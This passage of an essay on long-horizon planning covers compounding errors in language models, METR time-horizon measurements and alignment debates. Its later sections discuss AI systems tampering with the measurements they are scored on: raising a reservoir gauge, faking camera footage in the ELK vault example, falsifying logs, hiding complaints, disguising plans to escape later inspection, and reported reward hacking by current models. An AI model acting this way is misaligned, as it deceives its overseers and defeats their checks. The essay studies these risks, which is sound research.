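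Over many steps, one such mistake can lead to more. Their next example has five slot machines. The best pays out 75 per cent of the time and each of the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose a model trained on this expert picks machine 3 at random and loses.

The loss is three times as likely if machine 3 is a bad machine than if it is the best, so the chance that it is the best should fall from 20 per cent to about 8. But the model also updates on the choice of machine, because an expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best. The combined effect doubles the odds of machine 3 against each of the others, and the model's estimate rises to 33 per cent. Every further loss on machine 3 doubles the odds again, and every win multiplies them by 18. Playing a machine therefore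 raises the model's estimate that it is the best, win or lose, and makes the model more likely to play it again.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds with this mistake. In one, the model played the same wrong machine 19 times. In another it also settled on a wrong machine, and in the third it found the best one. In three runs without the mistake, the model tried more machines early on and mostly played the best one by the end. Six runs are only an illustration, but the pattern follows from the arithmetic.

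*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a system that learns to drive from recordings that show the dashboard. The brake light on the dashboard is usually on just before the driver brakes again, because a hazard on the road caused both. The system may learn to brake whenever the light is on. After braking once, it could then keep braking on an empty road.

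A rollout can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the weather on the reservoir stays the same from one day to the next 80 per cent of the time, and the predictor receives past gate settings and levels but not the weather. The planner evaluates opening the gate every day. The first opening raises the forecast's implied chance of a storm from 50 to 90 per cent. Because storms tend to last, day 2 begins with a 74 per cent chance of a storm, and the second opening raises this to about 96 per cent. The forecast chance that the lake rises therefore goes from 63.5 per cent on day 1 to about 67 per cent on day 2. The true chance is 37.5 per cent on both days, because the planned openings have no effect on the real weather.

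### Learning from effects, not from choices

The remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. If θ is the hidden fact (such as which machine is best), a is the action and o is the observation that follows, the model updates its belief about θ in proportion to

P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

when it watches an expert. When it chose the action itself, it should drop the middle term:

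P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

It can then learn from what its actions cause but not from the fact that it chose them.

An ordinary sequence model has no separate middle term to remove, so the training has to change. In Ortega and colleagues' *counterfactual teaching*, the model predicts the expert's next action and then takes its own. The expert, who knows θ, then reveals the right action. Training penalises the model for giving the expert's action too low a probability, but the sequence continues from the model's own action. The model therefore trains on many sequences in which its own actions were not informed by θ, and learns not to treat them as evidence about θ.

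This needs an expert who can respond during training. Recordings aren't enough, because if the model's action differs from the recorded one, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording might contain that action, but the hidden fact could have been different in that recording. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem and said it would need assumptions about the hidden causes.

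They also explain that the problem is small when the observations soon reveal what the expert knew, because the model's own actions then add almost nothing to the evidence. For example, a gate operator who can see the rain has no reason to infer the weather from the gate. The problem is greatest when the observations are ambiguous and the model can't collect more data to resolve them.

### When records are enough

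Records can show the effects of actions if they include every common cause of the action and the outcome. If the reservoir's operators had written down the weather, the planner could have calculated the 37.5 and 57.5 per cent from the table. *WhatIf* (2026) points out that an unobserved cause makes forecasts less certain but doesn't distort the estimated effects of actions, unless unrecorded information also influenced the choice of action. For example, rain in distant hills wouldn't distort these estimates if the operators didn't know about it. According to *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026), simulators that log everything usually record all the common causes, as do many robots working at a table. The paper says that in other settings researchers have to measure the error by intervening.

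The records must also contain each action in each relevant situation. If the operators had opened the gate in every storm, even perfect weather records couldn't show what happens when the gate stays shut in a storm.

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, examined what predictors do in states where the actions in the training data hardly vary. In one simulated task, an agent pushes a block into place, and the experts in the training data nearly always move towards the block when they are far from it. A predictor can fit these data by forecasting movement towards the block, whatever action it receives. To test this, the researchers changed the action while keeping the state the same, and the forecasts changed less in states where the experts had all acted alike. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) describes a growing number of studies that similarly found that world models for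 robots often produce plausible videos that don't reflect the action.

Nam and colleagues then tested the predictors on new goals, such as steering around the block instead of pushing it. The records covered every position and every action, but many of the combinations were rare. Planning with predictors that received exact positions still worked well when the agent only had to move through open space. It worked less well when the agent had to handle an object in a new way, and forecasting errors there were often 10 to 1,000 times larger than on the original task. Predictors that worked from images also had trouble with some of the open-space tasks. Gaps in the records are therefore less of a problem when an action has much the same effect everywhere.

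Varying the actions at random solves both problems. Suppose the operators toss a coin each morning to decide whether to open the gate. Storms are then equally common on open and shut days, so comparing how often the lake rises on each shows the gate's true effect, even if nobody records the weather. After about 100 days, the 20-point difference would equal two standard errors, whereas a century of ordinary records would still suggest the opposite effect. In this example, tossing the coin would only slightly increase how often the lake rises, from 45.5 to 47.5 per cent of days.

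In a simulator, developers can also run the same moment twice with different actions. Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, trained world models to predict the difference between two such runs. For one model, this reduced the error in the predicted physical effect by 13.5 per cent compared with training on the same runs without comparing them. Training a model this way from scratch made its ordinary forecasts less accurate, but fine-tuning an existing model did not in their tests. The method needs a simulator whose exact state can be saved and restored, so it can't be used on a real lake, whose past state can't be restored.

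Random trials are also hardest to arrange for decisions that matter over decades. Operators mostly dredge the lakes that are silting up fastest, so a predictor trained on a thousand reservoirs might learn to associate dredging with shallow lakes, and a planner using it might then reject dredging. Good records of each lake's silting rate would help correct this error. Without them, operators would have to dredge lakes chosen at random and wait twenty years to compare the results.

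## What language models show about long tasks

Language models write by predicting the next token, adding it to the text, and predicting again from the result, which makes them the largest test so far of what a repeated short-term predictor can do. Many now work as *agents*, which means they also write commands for software to run. The software then adds the results to the text that the model reads before its next prediction.

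The reservoir's planner uses its predictor to forecast the result of each gate setting, then chooses one. In an agent of this kind, the language model's prediction is itself the action. If the model predicts that the next line is a command to test a program, the software runs the test. The agent also receives real observations during the task, such as the test result from the computer, just as the planner receives the morning reading from the gauge.

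An agent that gets through a thousand steps has therefore shown that it can keep choosing sensible next steps while it sees the results, but not that it could have forecast the thousandth step from the first. Similarly, operators can keep the lake at 40 metres by reading the gauge every morning without being able to forecast the year's rain.

### A small chance of error at every step

Suppose that each step has the same chance e of going wrong, and that one wrong step spoils the result. The chance of getting through H steps is then

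(1 − e)ᴴ.

If e is 1 per cent, half of all runs fail within about 69 steps. If e is 0.1 per cent, half fail within about 693 steps, and only about one run in 22,000 gets through 10,000 steps.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has used this argument against models that generate text token by token. He titled a 2023 slide "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Rohatgi and colleagues cite him among those who have speculated that compounding errors are a fundamental limitation, though in theory errors need not grow with length if the model class is well-specified. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but notes that it assumes a constant error rate, independent errors, and a model that never recovers from an error.

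*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate that a model can complete ln s/ln(1 − e) steps at a given success rate s. Improving accuracy per step from 99 to 99.5 per cent barely shows on a short test, but it raises the number of steps the model can complete half the time from 69 to 138. Tests made up of short tasks can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

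### When the model can repair its mistakes

Suppose instead that a run can recover, as degraded blocks of video can in the *LongForcing* model. Each step has a 1 per cent chance of taking an on-track run off track, and a 20 per cent chance of bringing an off-track run back. If r is the chance of repair, the chance of being on track after n steps is

r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ.

The first term is 95.2 per cent, and the second is close to zero by step 20. Runs therefore spend about 95 per cent of their time on track, whether they last for a hundred steps or a million. This model suits tasks such as programming, where an early mistake doesn't matter if the finished program works.

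An agent has to notice a mistake before it can repair it. Tests can reveal mistakes in a program, and a proof checker can reveal them in a mathematical proof by accepting or rejecting each step. Miranda suggests comparing language models with and without such a checker to see which formula fits their success at different task lengths, but reports no results.

Some mistakes can't be repaired, such as deleting the only copy of a file. If one error in ten is of this kind, the chance of being on track falls to a half after about 680 steps, ten times as many as without repair. But the decline is exponential again, and its rate depends almost entirely on the irreparable errors.

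### Adding numbers for a hundred turns

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. In the main experiment, the models answered without writing out any reasoning.

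All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but larger models stayed accurate for more turns. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, which means an average error rate of at least 4.5 per cent a turn.

A wrong total stays wrong even if the model adds the next number correctly, just as an error in the water level persists while the lake's outlets are shut. The researchers therefore also scored each addition separately, counting it as correct if the new total followed from the old one. This score fell over the turns, so the models were making new mistakes more often as well as carrying old ones forward.

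The cause could have been the growing length of the text or the mistakes in it. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) were still almost perfect, so length alone hardly affected them. But their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*.

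They suggest that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation, because a text that contains mistakes is likely to contain more. Suppose 95 per cent of texts come from careful writers, who make a mistake on 1 per cent of steps, and the rest from careless writers, who make one on 20 per cent. At the start of a text, the estimated chance of a mistake is about 2 per cent. After one mistake, the writer is about as likely to be careless as careful, so the estimate for the next step rises to about 11 per cent. Making one mistake therefore makes a model that imitates these texts more likely to make another. Ortega and colleagues' slot-machine player went wrong in a similar way when it treated its own choices as evidence about what the expert knew.

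LeCun's formula assumes that the error rate is constant and that errors are independent. Self-conditioning violates both assumptions and makes long runs less reliable than the formula predicts. But the effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that reason in writing before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same whether the history contained no errors or only errors.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. These versions' training with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good results, may have weakened their tendency to continue the text in the same style. The models also didn't see their reasoning from earlier turns, so they may have started each turn afresh. Their written reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers. They may have recalculated the total from the words they had received, which were true inputs, instead of from their own earlier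 outputs.

Removing older turns from the text also helped a model that did not reason in writing. Asking models to check their earlier totals had mixed results, because the checks lengthened the text and contained mistakes of their own.

Written reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. When models received a whole list of words at once and had to reach 80 per cent accuracy, those that answered directly could add no more than six numbers. Among those that reasoned first, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent and equally likely at each addition, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 additions.

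The researchers also looked for self-conditioning in records of agents failing at more realistic tasks. They estimated that something similar occurred in about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33 per cent on a simulated shopping site and 48 per cent on simulated household tasks. These estimates depend on their judgement of what caused each failure.

The models in these experiments date from 2025, and at least one newer model can do far more without written reasoning. *Think Fast*, which used data up to April 2026, measured models answering this way by how long a person would need for the tasks they complete half the time. Its median prediction was that this time could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. A follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, finds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably already reaches 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough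 because Astra completed nearly all of the test. Astra clearly improved on chains of look-ups, which resemble the dictionary task, so it can follow longer chains. This result doesn't show whether its own errors still lead to more errors.

### A half-life for AI agents

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tests agents on more varied work, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It times skilled people on most of the tasks and estimates their times for the rest. An agent's 50 per cent *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that METR predicts the agent has a 50 per cent chance of completing.

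METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* emphasizes that a time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Agents typically finish tasks several times faster than people. The measure also doesn't indicate how far ahead an agent can forecast. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems.

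*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed a simple explanation for METR's results: an agent's chance of failing is the same for each minute the task would take a person. Each agent would then have a half-life. If it completes half of one-hour tasks, it would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens. The explanation fit METR's data reasonably well, which Ord took as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

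On this account, an agent's 80 per cent horizon should be about 0.32 (ln 0.8/ln 0.5) times its 50 per cent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. For Claude Opus 4.5, on METR's original set of tasks, the horizons were 27 minutes and 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of only 0.09.

METR doesn't assume a constant failure rate. It fits the curve

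chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵝ),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon and β sets how steeply success declines. The 80 per cent horizon is then h × (1/4)^(1/β), so the figures for Opus 4.5 imply a β of about 0.58. The two curves give quite different success rates for an agent with this 50 per cent horizon:

| Length of task | Constant failure rate | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
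| 1 minute | 99.8% | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 6% | 30% |

Much of this gap may come from a few failures on easy tasks. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a failure there flattens the whole fitted curve. To show the effect, METR (2026) replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect scores. This lowered the 50 per cent horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better, and almost doubled the 80 per cent horizon to more than 2 hours. The ratio rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.2.

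Ord withdrew the hypothesis that AI agents fail at a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). A reanalysis of METR's data had modeled the chance of success on a task of length t as exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), where s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Ord was still puzzled by Opus 4.5, which had a k similar to other agents' even though the gap between its two horizons was unusually large.

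The choice of curve matters even more at high reliability. The 99 per cent horizon is about 20 times shorter under this curve than under METR's, and Ord says the data don't show which to prefer.

### Easy tasks and hard ones

A low ratio can also arise when some tasks are much harder than others, even if the failure rate is constant within each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on 40 per cent of tasks and 18 hours on the rest. Its overall 80 per cent horizon is 28 minutes and its 50 per cent horizon is 4 hours 46 minutes, almost exactly the figures for Opus 4.5. On tasks of four hours or more, the agent fails nearly all the hard ones, so any further decline in its success rate comes from the easier ones and is much slower.

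Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and METR reports that its tasks do differ a great deal. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that neither type of curve can rule out a failure rate that *rises* within a task, even with perfect data. Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to complete a two-hour task twice in a row as to complete a four-hour task of the same kind once. This holds for any half-life, and therefore for a mixture of easy and hard tasks. With a constant failure rate, the task length at which an agent has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding on all of four attempts should therefore be a quarter of its ordinary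 50 per cent horizon.

Zhao cites an analysis in which this horizon was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one, which points to a rising failure rate. Zhao's own estimates gave no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model, and they suggested a rising rate for the five strongest models in METR's older data. In the newer data, the main analysis suggested a rising rate for nine of the ten strongest models, but none of the ten showed it clearly when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed.

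These results depend on assumptions, including that separate attempts are independent and that a long task is like a short one continued. A task's difficulty might instead grow faster than the time a person needs to complete it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to observe the same task at several lengths, as Sinha and colleagues did with their sums.

METR's figures also provide little evidence about work in which mistakes can't be undone. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of its tasks are "punishing". Much of an agent's success on these tasks might come from fixing its mistakes, and it might do far worse where it can't fix them.

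### The latest measurements

METR's set of about 230 tasks became too easy to measure the strongest models well. Its estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand,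 and finishing some week-long tasks does not establish a precise horizon of a week.

The update also added more open-ended tasks, on which the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, says METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the length of real research tasks at OpenAI that its models completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend implied.

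### Did the skill carry over, or did developers train it?

Skill at short steps may carry over to long tasks, so that models can do longer tasks just by making fewer mistakes per step. Or developers may have had to train models on longer tasks to get each increase in length. Christiano's argument depends on skill carrying over to horizons longer than those in training, since nobody can wait for the results of thousands of 10,000-day plans.

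The dictionary experiment gives some evidence that skill carries over. Sinha and colleagues didn't train the models on the task, yet larger models kept accurate totals for longer, even when smaller ones were already almost perfect at a single turn. But the longest runs of additions came from models that reason before they answer. Developers had trained many of these with reinforcement learning, which may already have included long chains of steps.

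The speed of progress is also consistent with both explanations. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since. It expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computation. Such a slowdown would suggest that much of the recent gain came from a new kind of training. The reported figures from November 2026 show no slowdown yet, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

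The weaker results on judgement seem at first to support the view that developers had to train models specifically to get these gains. Reinforcement learning is easiest to use when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and Newsroom America says this kind of training has driven progress in both. If skill at short steps were enough, one might expect the models to be as good at designing evaluations as they are at coding and mathematics.

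But when results can be checked, the agent can also find and repair mistakes as it works. In the repair model, cutting the chance of repair from 20 per cent to 1 per cent reduces the time spent on track from 95 per cent to 50 per cent, with no change in the error rate. Language models could therefore be equally good at individual steps in both kinds of work and still do much worse at work that depends on judgement.

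A better test would be to train language models on tasks up to a known length, then try them on tasks of the same kind that are two, four and eight times as long. Myers and colleagues ran this kind of test on simulated robots and found that success usually fell as the distance grew. METR's horizons can't replace such a test because they don't include the lengths of the tasks each model trained on.

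Even if skill carried over well in coding, a 10,000-day plan might be more like the judgement tasks. A coding agent can run a test within minutes and correct its mistake, but an agent that chose the wrong site for a second dam might not discover the error for years.

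## What a system that plans further than it was trained would pursue

A planner with perfect forecasts for the next 10,000 days would still need a score to rank the predicted outcomes. People usually have to base that score on something they can measure. A longer plan gives the planner more ways to raise the score without improving what people care about.

### The lake and the gauge

Until now, the reservoir's "level" has meant the number on the gauge, because the gauge and the lake agreed apart from small errors. Suppose that the planner can now order maintenance work as well as gate settings, and that the predictor has learned from past repairs that raising the gauge lowers its reading. The dam's insurer requires a level below 42 metres all year, and the lake would otherwise stand at 43. The predictor forecasts the results of two plans:

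| Plan for the year | Lake level | Gauge reading | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release water | 41.5 m | 41.5 m | £3.65 million |
| Raise the gauge by 1.5 metres | 43 m | 41.5 m | £0.3 million |

A planner scored on the lake's true level releases water, while one scored on the gauge reading and the cost raises the gauge. Both use the same correct forecasts. The policy that stopped the monsters shooting in the imitation of Doom exploited the predictor's mistakes, so a better predictor would have helped there, but here it would only make the tampering more reliable.

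The planner's choice also depends on how far ahead it plans. Releasing water costs £10,000 a day in lost electricity, while raising the gauge costs £300,000 once. Over a week, releasing water is much cheaper, so even the planner with the flawed score does it. The costs are equal at 30 days, and after that raising the gauge is cheaper. This planner could therefore pass every test of up to four weeks, then start tampering when its horizon reached a year, with the same score throughout.

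A longer horizon also gives people more time to notice that the gauge has been tampered with. If inspectors reset it every two weeks, the planner would have to spend £300,000 each time to save £140,000. But the inspectors' reports are measurements too, and a planner with enough options might find a way to influence them.

### A diamond on camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. The vault has too many moving parts for its owners to control, so an AI system operates it. The system's predictor takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. People judge some of the predicted footage, a model learns to predict their judgements, and a planner searches for actions that lead to footage they would approve of. The chosen actions may be too complicated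 for anyone to follow. They might stop a thief, but they might also replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

Christiano and colleagues support installing many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable planner might get around them all. They also think it is dangerous to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. An AI could help design new sensors and experiments that would expose tampering, but the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes cases where its author thinks such proposals would fail.

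Developers would prefer to get the information from the predictor. If it correctly predicts what a camera will show after someone tampers with it, its internal calculations must somehow reflect the tampering. Developers could add a *reporter*, an extra output that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They could train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, then hope that it answers correctly in harder cases.

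Two different reporters could pass this training. One translates the predictor's own picture of events into human terms. The other gives the answer a person would reach from the footage. They agree whenever people are right, so a training set without mistakes can't distinguish them, and mistakes favour the reporter that imitates people. If the reservoir's staff label 1,000 cases and get 10 wrong, the translator matches 990 of the labels and the imitator matches all 1,000.

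This shows only that the training could fail. Christiano and colleagues want methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject a method as soon as they find a plausible counterexample. They also think translation may be the most natural way for a reporter to answer, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes checking why the diamond appears on camera. Researchers would find the normal explanation in cases without tampering, then test whether it also holds in a new case. When the reservoir's gauge reads 41.5 metres, the normal explanation is that the lake is at 41.5 metres. If it reads 41.5 because a crew has raised it, that explanation fails even though the reading looks ordinary. The check would also have to allow for harmless changes, such as a new type of gauge.

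### Getting what people measure

The first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes how a similar problem could spread through society. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can build a predictive model of Bob and search for actions that will win his vote. Helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice is much harder, because trial and error can't show whether the result is the kind of society he wants. Christiano drew the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime. Police forces could improve their figures by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. People would correct the measures for a while, but he feared that the corrections would eventually become too complex for human reasoning.

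Applied to long plans, his argument has four steps:

1. Developers don't understand how their systems work in enough detail to design their goals, so they select systems by results.
2. They can select only by results that they can measure.
3. Some method, such as repeating a short-term predictor, lets systems plan over longer periods than their training covered.
4. That method need not replace the measured goal with the intended one.

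If all four hold, a system may pursue a long-run version of whatever was easy to measure. Ngo objected that a system with a detailed understanding of the world doesn't need trial and error. Christiano agreed that the system would understand what it was doing, but said the people selecting it would not.

Christiano did not think this outcome was inevitable. He expected that techniques for making systems pursue hard-to-measure goals would probably succeed, and his essay describes what happens if they fail. Its second part deals with systems that seek influence, whatever their final goal, and do well in training because that is a good way to gain it. He expected real systems to have mixed motives, as people do. Some human desires look like extensions of evolutionary fitness, such as wanting children even in unfamiliar surroundings or caring about a legacy, but people also want many things that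 have little to do with fitness.

### Following instructions or earning a high rating

Ngo mainly objected to the idea that a narrow goal would carry over to longer tasks. Reducing reported crime over a long period is a very different task from reducing it over a short one, so training on the short version leaves the long-run goal badly underspecified. He thought systems were more likely to learn a general motive to follow instructions, because developers can train them on instructions for a huge variety of tasks, many of them simulated. Such a system would have no strong bias towards goals that are easy to measure.

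Christiano replied that the same training fits another general motive equally well, that of doing whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. Long tasks are equally unfamiliar to a system with either motive. He also thought a system that followed instructions without regard to the ratings would probably do significantly worse in training.

Suppose the operators tell a system to keep the town safe, and they rate the system by the gauge. In week-long training tasks, releasing water both makes the town safe and earns the highest rating, so the operators can't tell which of the two the system is aiming for. They might find out only when it makes a year-long plan and could raise the gauge.

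Even "a high rating" is ambiguous as a goal. Christiano pointed out that a system could try to control the number that reaches the training algorithm, the entry in the dataset, or the signal that reaches the sensor. He thought that, in the extreme, such goals gradually become the pursuit of influence in general. A system might also discover that nobody was training it any longer, and its goal would then be unclear.

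Ngo offered a tentative reason to expect the better motive. A system in training responds to people's instructions but usually doesn't observe its reward. For most of training it may not have a concept of reward, just as people didn't evolve a concept of fitness. Its goals would therefore form more naturally around what people want. He conceded that a system able to fool people would get more reward by aiming for high ratings, but he expected its main motives to form before it was good at fooling them. Christiano answered that models were already responding to quirks in how people evaluated them.

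There is now more evidence that systems exploit their evaluations. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Rohin Shah, who leads work on AI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, didn't dispute that current models do a lot of *reward hacking*, earning a high score without doing the task as intended. This evidence counts somewhat against Ngo's hope that the better motive would come first, but it doesn't show that these models would still aim for a high score on a task lasting years.

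### Feedback for training and feedback for judging

Ngo also distinguished feedback cheap enough to train on from feedback people use to judge a finished system and decide whether to withdraw it. For example, operators might train a system on gauge readings from millions of simulated weeks, then have an engineer inspect the dam after a year of real use. One participant in the discussion suggested that the second kind could be 1,000 to 10,000 times as expensive, because developers need it only once per system.

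A system trained only on gauge readings never practises deceiving the engineer, so if it passes the inspection, a desire for low readings is a poor explanation of its success. Ngo argued that the more training differs from the inspection, the fewer motives that are bad for the town would let a system do well on both. He expected thorough inspections, with whole academic disciplines studying the most powerful systems for years. He also thought that selecting systems by their results after a year was too slow to put much pressure on them to fool the inspectors.

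Christiano expected developers to narrow the difference, since they want systems that do well on the slow feedback. Training on predictions of the engineer's verdict, for example, would give the system plenty of practice at earning a good one. He also thought the two kinds of feedback differed only in degree, whereas what people want is a different kind of thing, which they can't define clearly. A system might therefore generalise from the gauge to the inspection but not from the inspection to safety.

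Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the inspection is closer to the training or to what people really want. Ngo's argument is strong if the inspection is an independent check of the dam, but passing it reveals little if it mostly consists of reading the gauge for longer.

Long tests may not show which motive a system has. Christiano noted that a system aiming for high ratings and one seeking influence could both behave well over long periods, so developers couldn't use such tests to learn which training methods produce good motives. By the end of the exchange, Ngo found a general desire for high ratings more plausible than a narrow desire to reduce crime reports, though he had no strong opinion on how likely it was. Christiano put the chance of getting a good motive, if people really tried, at no less than 25 or 50 per cent and no more than 50 or 75 per cent.

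### Does anyone need a long-term planner?

In 2022, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accepted that AI systems with long-term goals might exist, but doubted that these systems would have a decisive advantage over people assisted by AI with short-term goals. They called a goal short-term if people can judge the work on its own merits, as they can with a bridge design or a piece of software. A company's strategy is long-term because nobody can judge it with confidence until the company has tried it. As a thought experiment, they compared a firm run entirely by AI with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers.

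Their main reason is that extra forecasting skill helps less at long horizons, as with the weather. They also cited Swedish army test scores, in which chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors about 1.2. They took this as a sign that long-term decisions depend less on the abilities at which AI might excel. Christiano thought the data supported almost no conclusion, because chief executives are still unusually able, the tests cover only some abilities, and experience matters a lot.

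The argument from unpredictability is stronger, but it mainly counts against elaborate plans that depend on foreseeing particular events. A system that saves money and keeps its options open can prepare for a rival's move in year ten without predicting it.

Barak and Edelman also argued that training on short tasks gives a system little reason to develop long-term goals. They imagined GPT-3, an early language model, writing "blah" again and again. Each of the first ten repetitions might have a log loss of 10, but later ones would be so easy to predict that they would have almost none. If ordinary text has an average loss of 3 per token, repeating "blah" would give a lower total loss after about 33 tokens. GPT-3 doesn't do this because it was trained to predict each token of text that people had written, and its own output had no effect on that text.

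Writing "blah" resembles raising the gauge, because both hurt at the start and help at every later step. Training on fixed text never rewards this tradeoff, but reinforcement learning can if the score covers a whole run of the system's own actions.

Christiano agreed that short, well-defined tasks would tend to be AI's relative strength. But he pointed out that language models have learned a good deal about how the world changes over long periods, even though they are trained to predict the next token. He therefore expected that developers could quickly train a capable model to pursue a long-term goal. The model could be dangerous even if it were no better than people at long-term planning, because it could pursue that goal using exceptional short-term skills, such as hacking or persuasion.

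A defender of the essay predicted that long-running systems would be made of parts that each make progress people can follow, just as a self-driving car would cross the United States by driving from one point to the next. Christiano thought something like this was the most likely outcome. He was more worried about developers penalising individual steps they dislike while still selecting systems for success, because this could teach a system to disguise its plan.

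### How corrections can lengthen a goal

In the comments on Barak and Edelman's essay, Christiano described how developers could create a long-term goal by accident. Suppose a company trains an AI system to write software and rewards it for results in the first hour of use, such as favourable user reports. The system can earn the reward by writing either good software or software that falsifies logs and hides complaints. If the company discovers some of this tampering months later, it can add those cases to the training as examples of what not to do.

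The system may then learn not to tamper, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that the company would later discover. To do the latter, it must consider what people will find out over the following months, even though each task still takes an hour.

Selection could have the same effect. In Christiano's example, 95 per cent of systems have short-term goals and 5 per cent have long-term ones. The short-term systems tamper whenever it benefits them, so the company eventually catches and removes them. The remaining systems have a better record, but they have long-term goals.

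Christiano guessed that tampering had a 40 per cent chance of becoming a significant problem if training methods stayed roughly the same. A commenter doubted that companies would ignore it, because a company that uses a dishonest system suffers much of the harm itself, as it would with a dishonest employee. Christiano agreed that tampering would probably hurt profits, but he thought companies could often remove the visible cases quickly with a little more training, leaving the cases nobody had noticed.

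This makes Ngo's distinction useful in practice. If the operators keep the engineer's inspection out of training, passing it is some evidence that the dam is safe. Each time they train the system on the engineer's findings, the next pass is weaker evidence, because the system may have learned what the engineer checks.

### Training runs of a week or a month

Shah argued in the same interview that the length of training tasks limits the goals that systems are likely to learn. He expected developers to use reinforcement learning on tasks lasting "a week or a month at most", not a year. If this training accidentally rewarded deception, he thought the system would naturally learn to take opportunities to get a high score by the end of the week. Taking over the world would be worthwhile only for a system with a much longer-term goal. He didn't rule out that deception learned on short tasks would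 carry over to long ones, but he saw no good argument for expecting it by default.

Under Shah's argument, a system could still tamper if doing so benefited it within the training period. In the reservoir example, a planner with a horizon of a week would leave the gauge alone, but one with a horizon of a month would be close to raising it. The argument also gives a reason to doubt Christiano's assumption that a system's goals would extend further into the future as its ability to plan did. A system might be able to forecast 10,000 days ahead but aim only for a good score on Friday, and it would then use the long forecast only if doing so helped it get that score.

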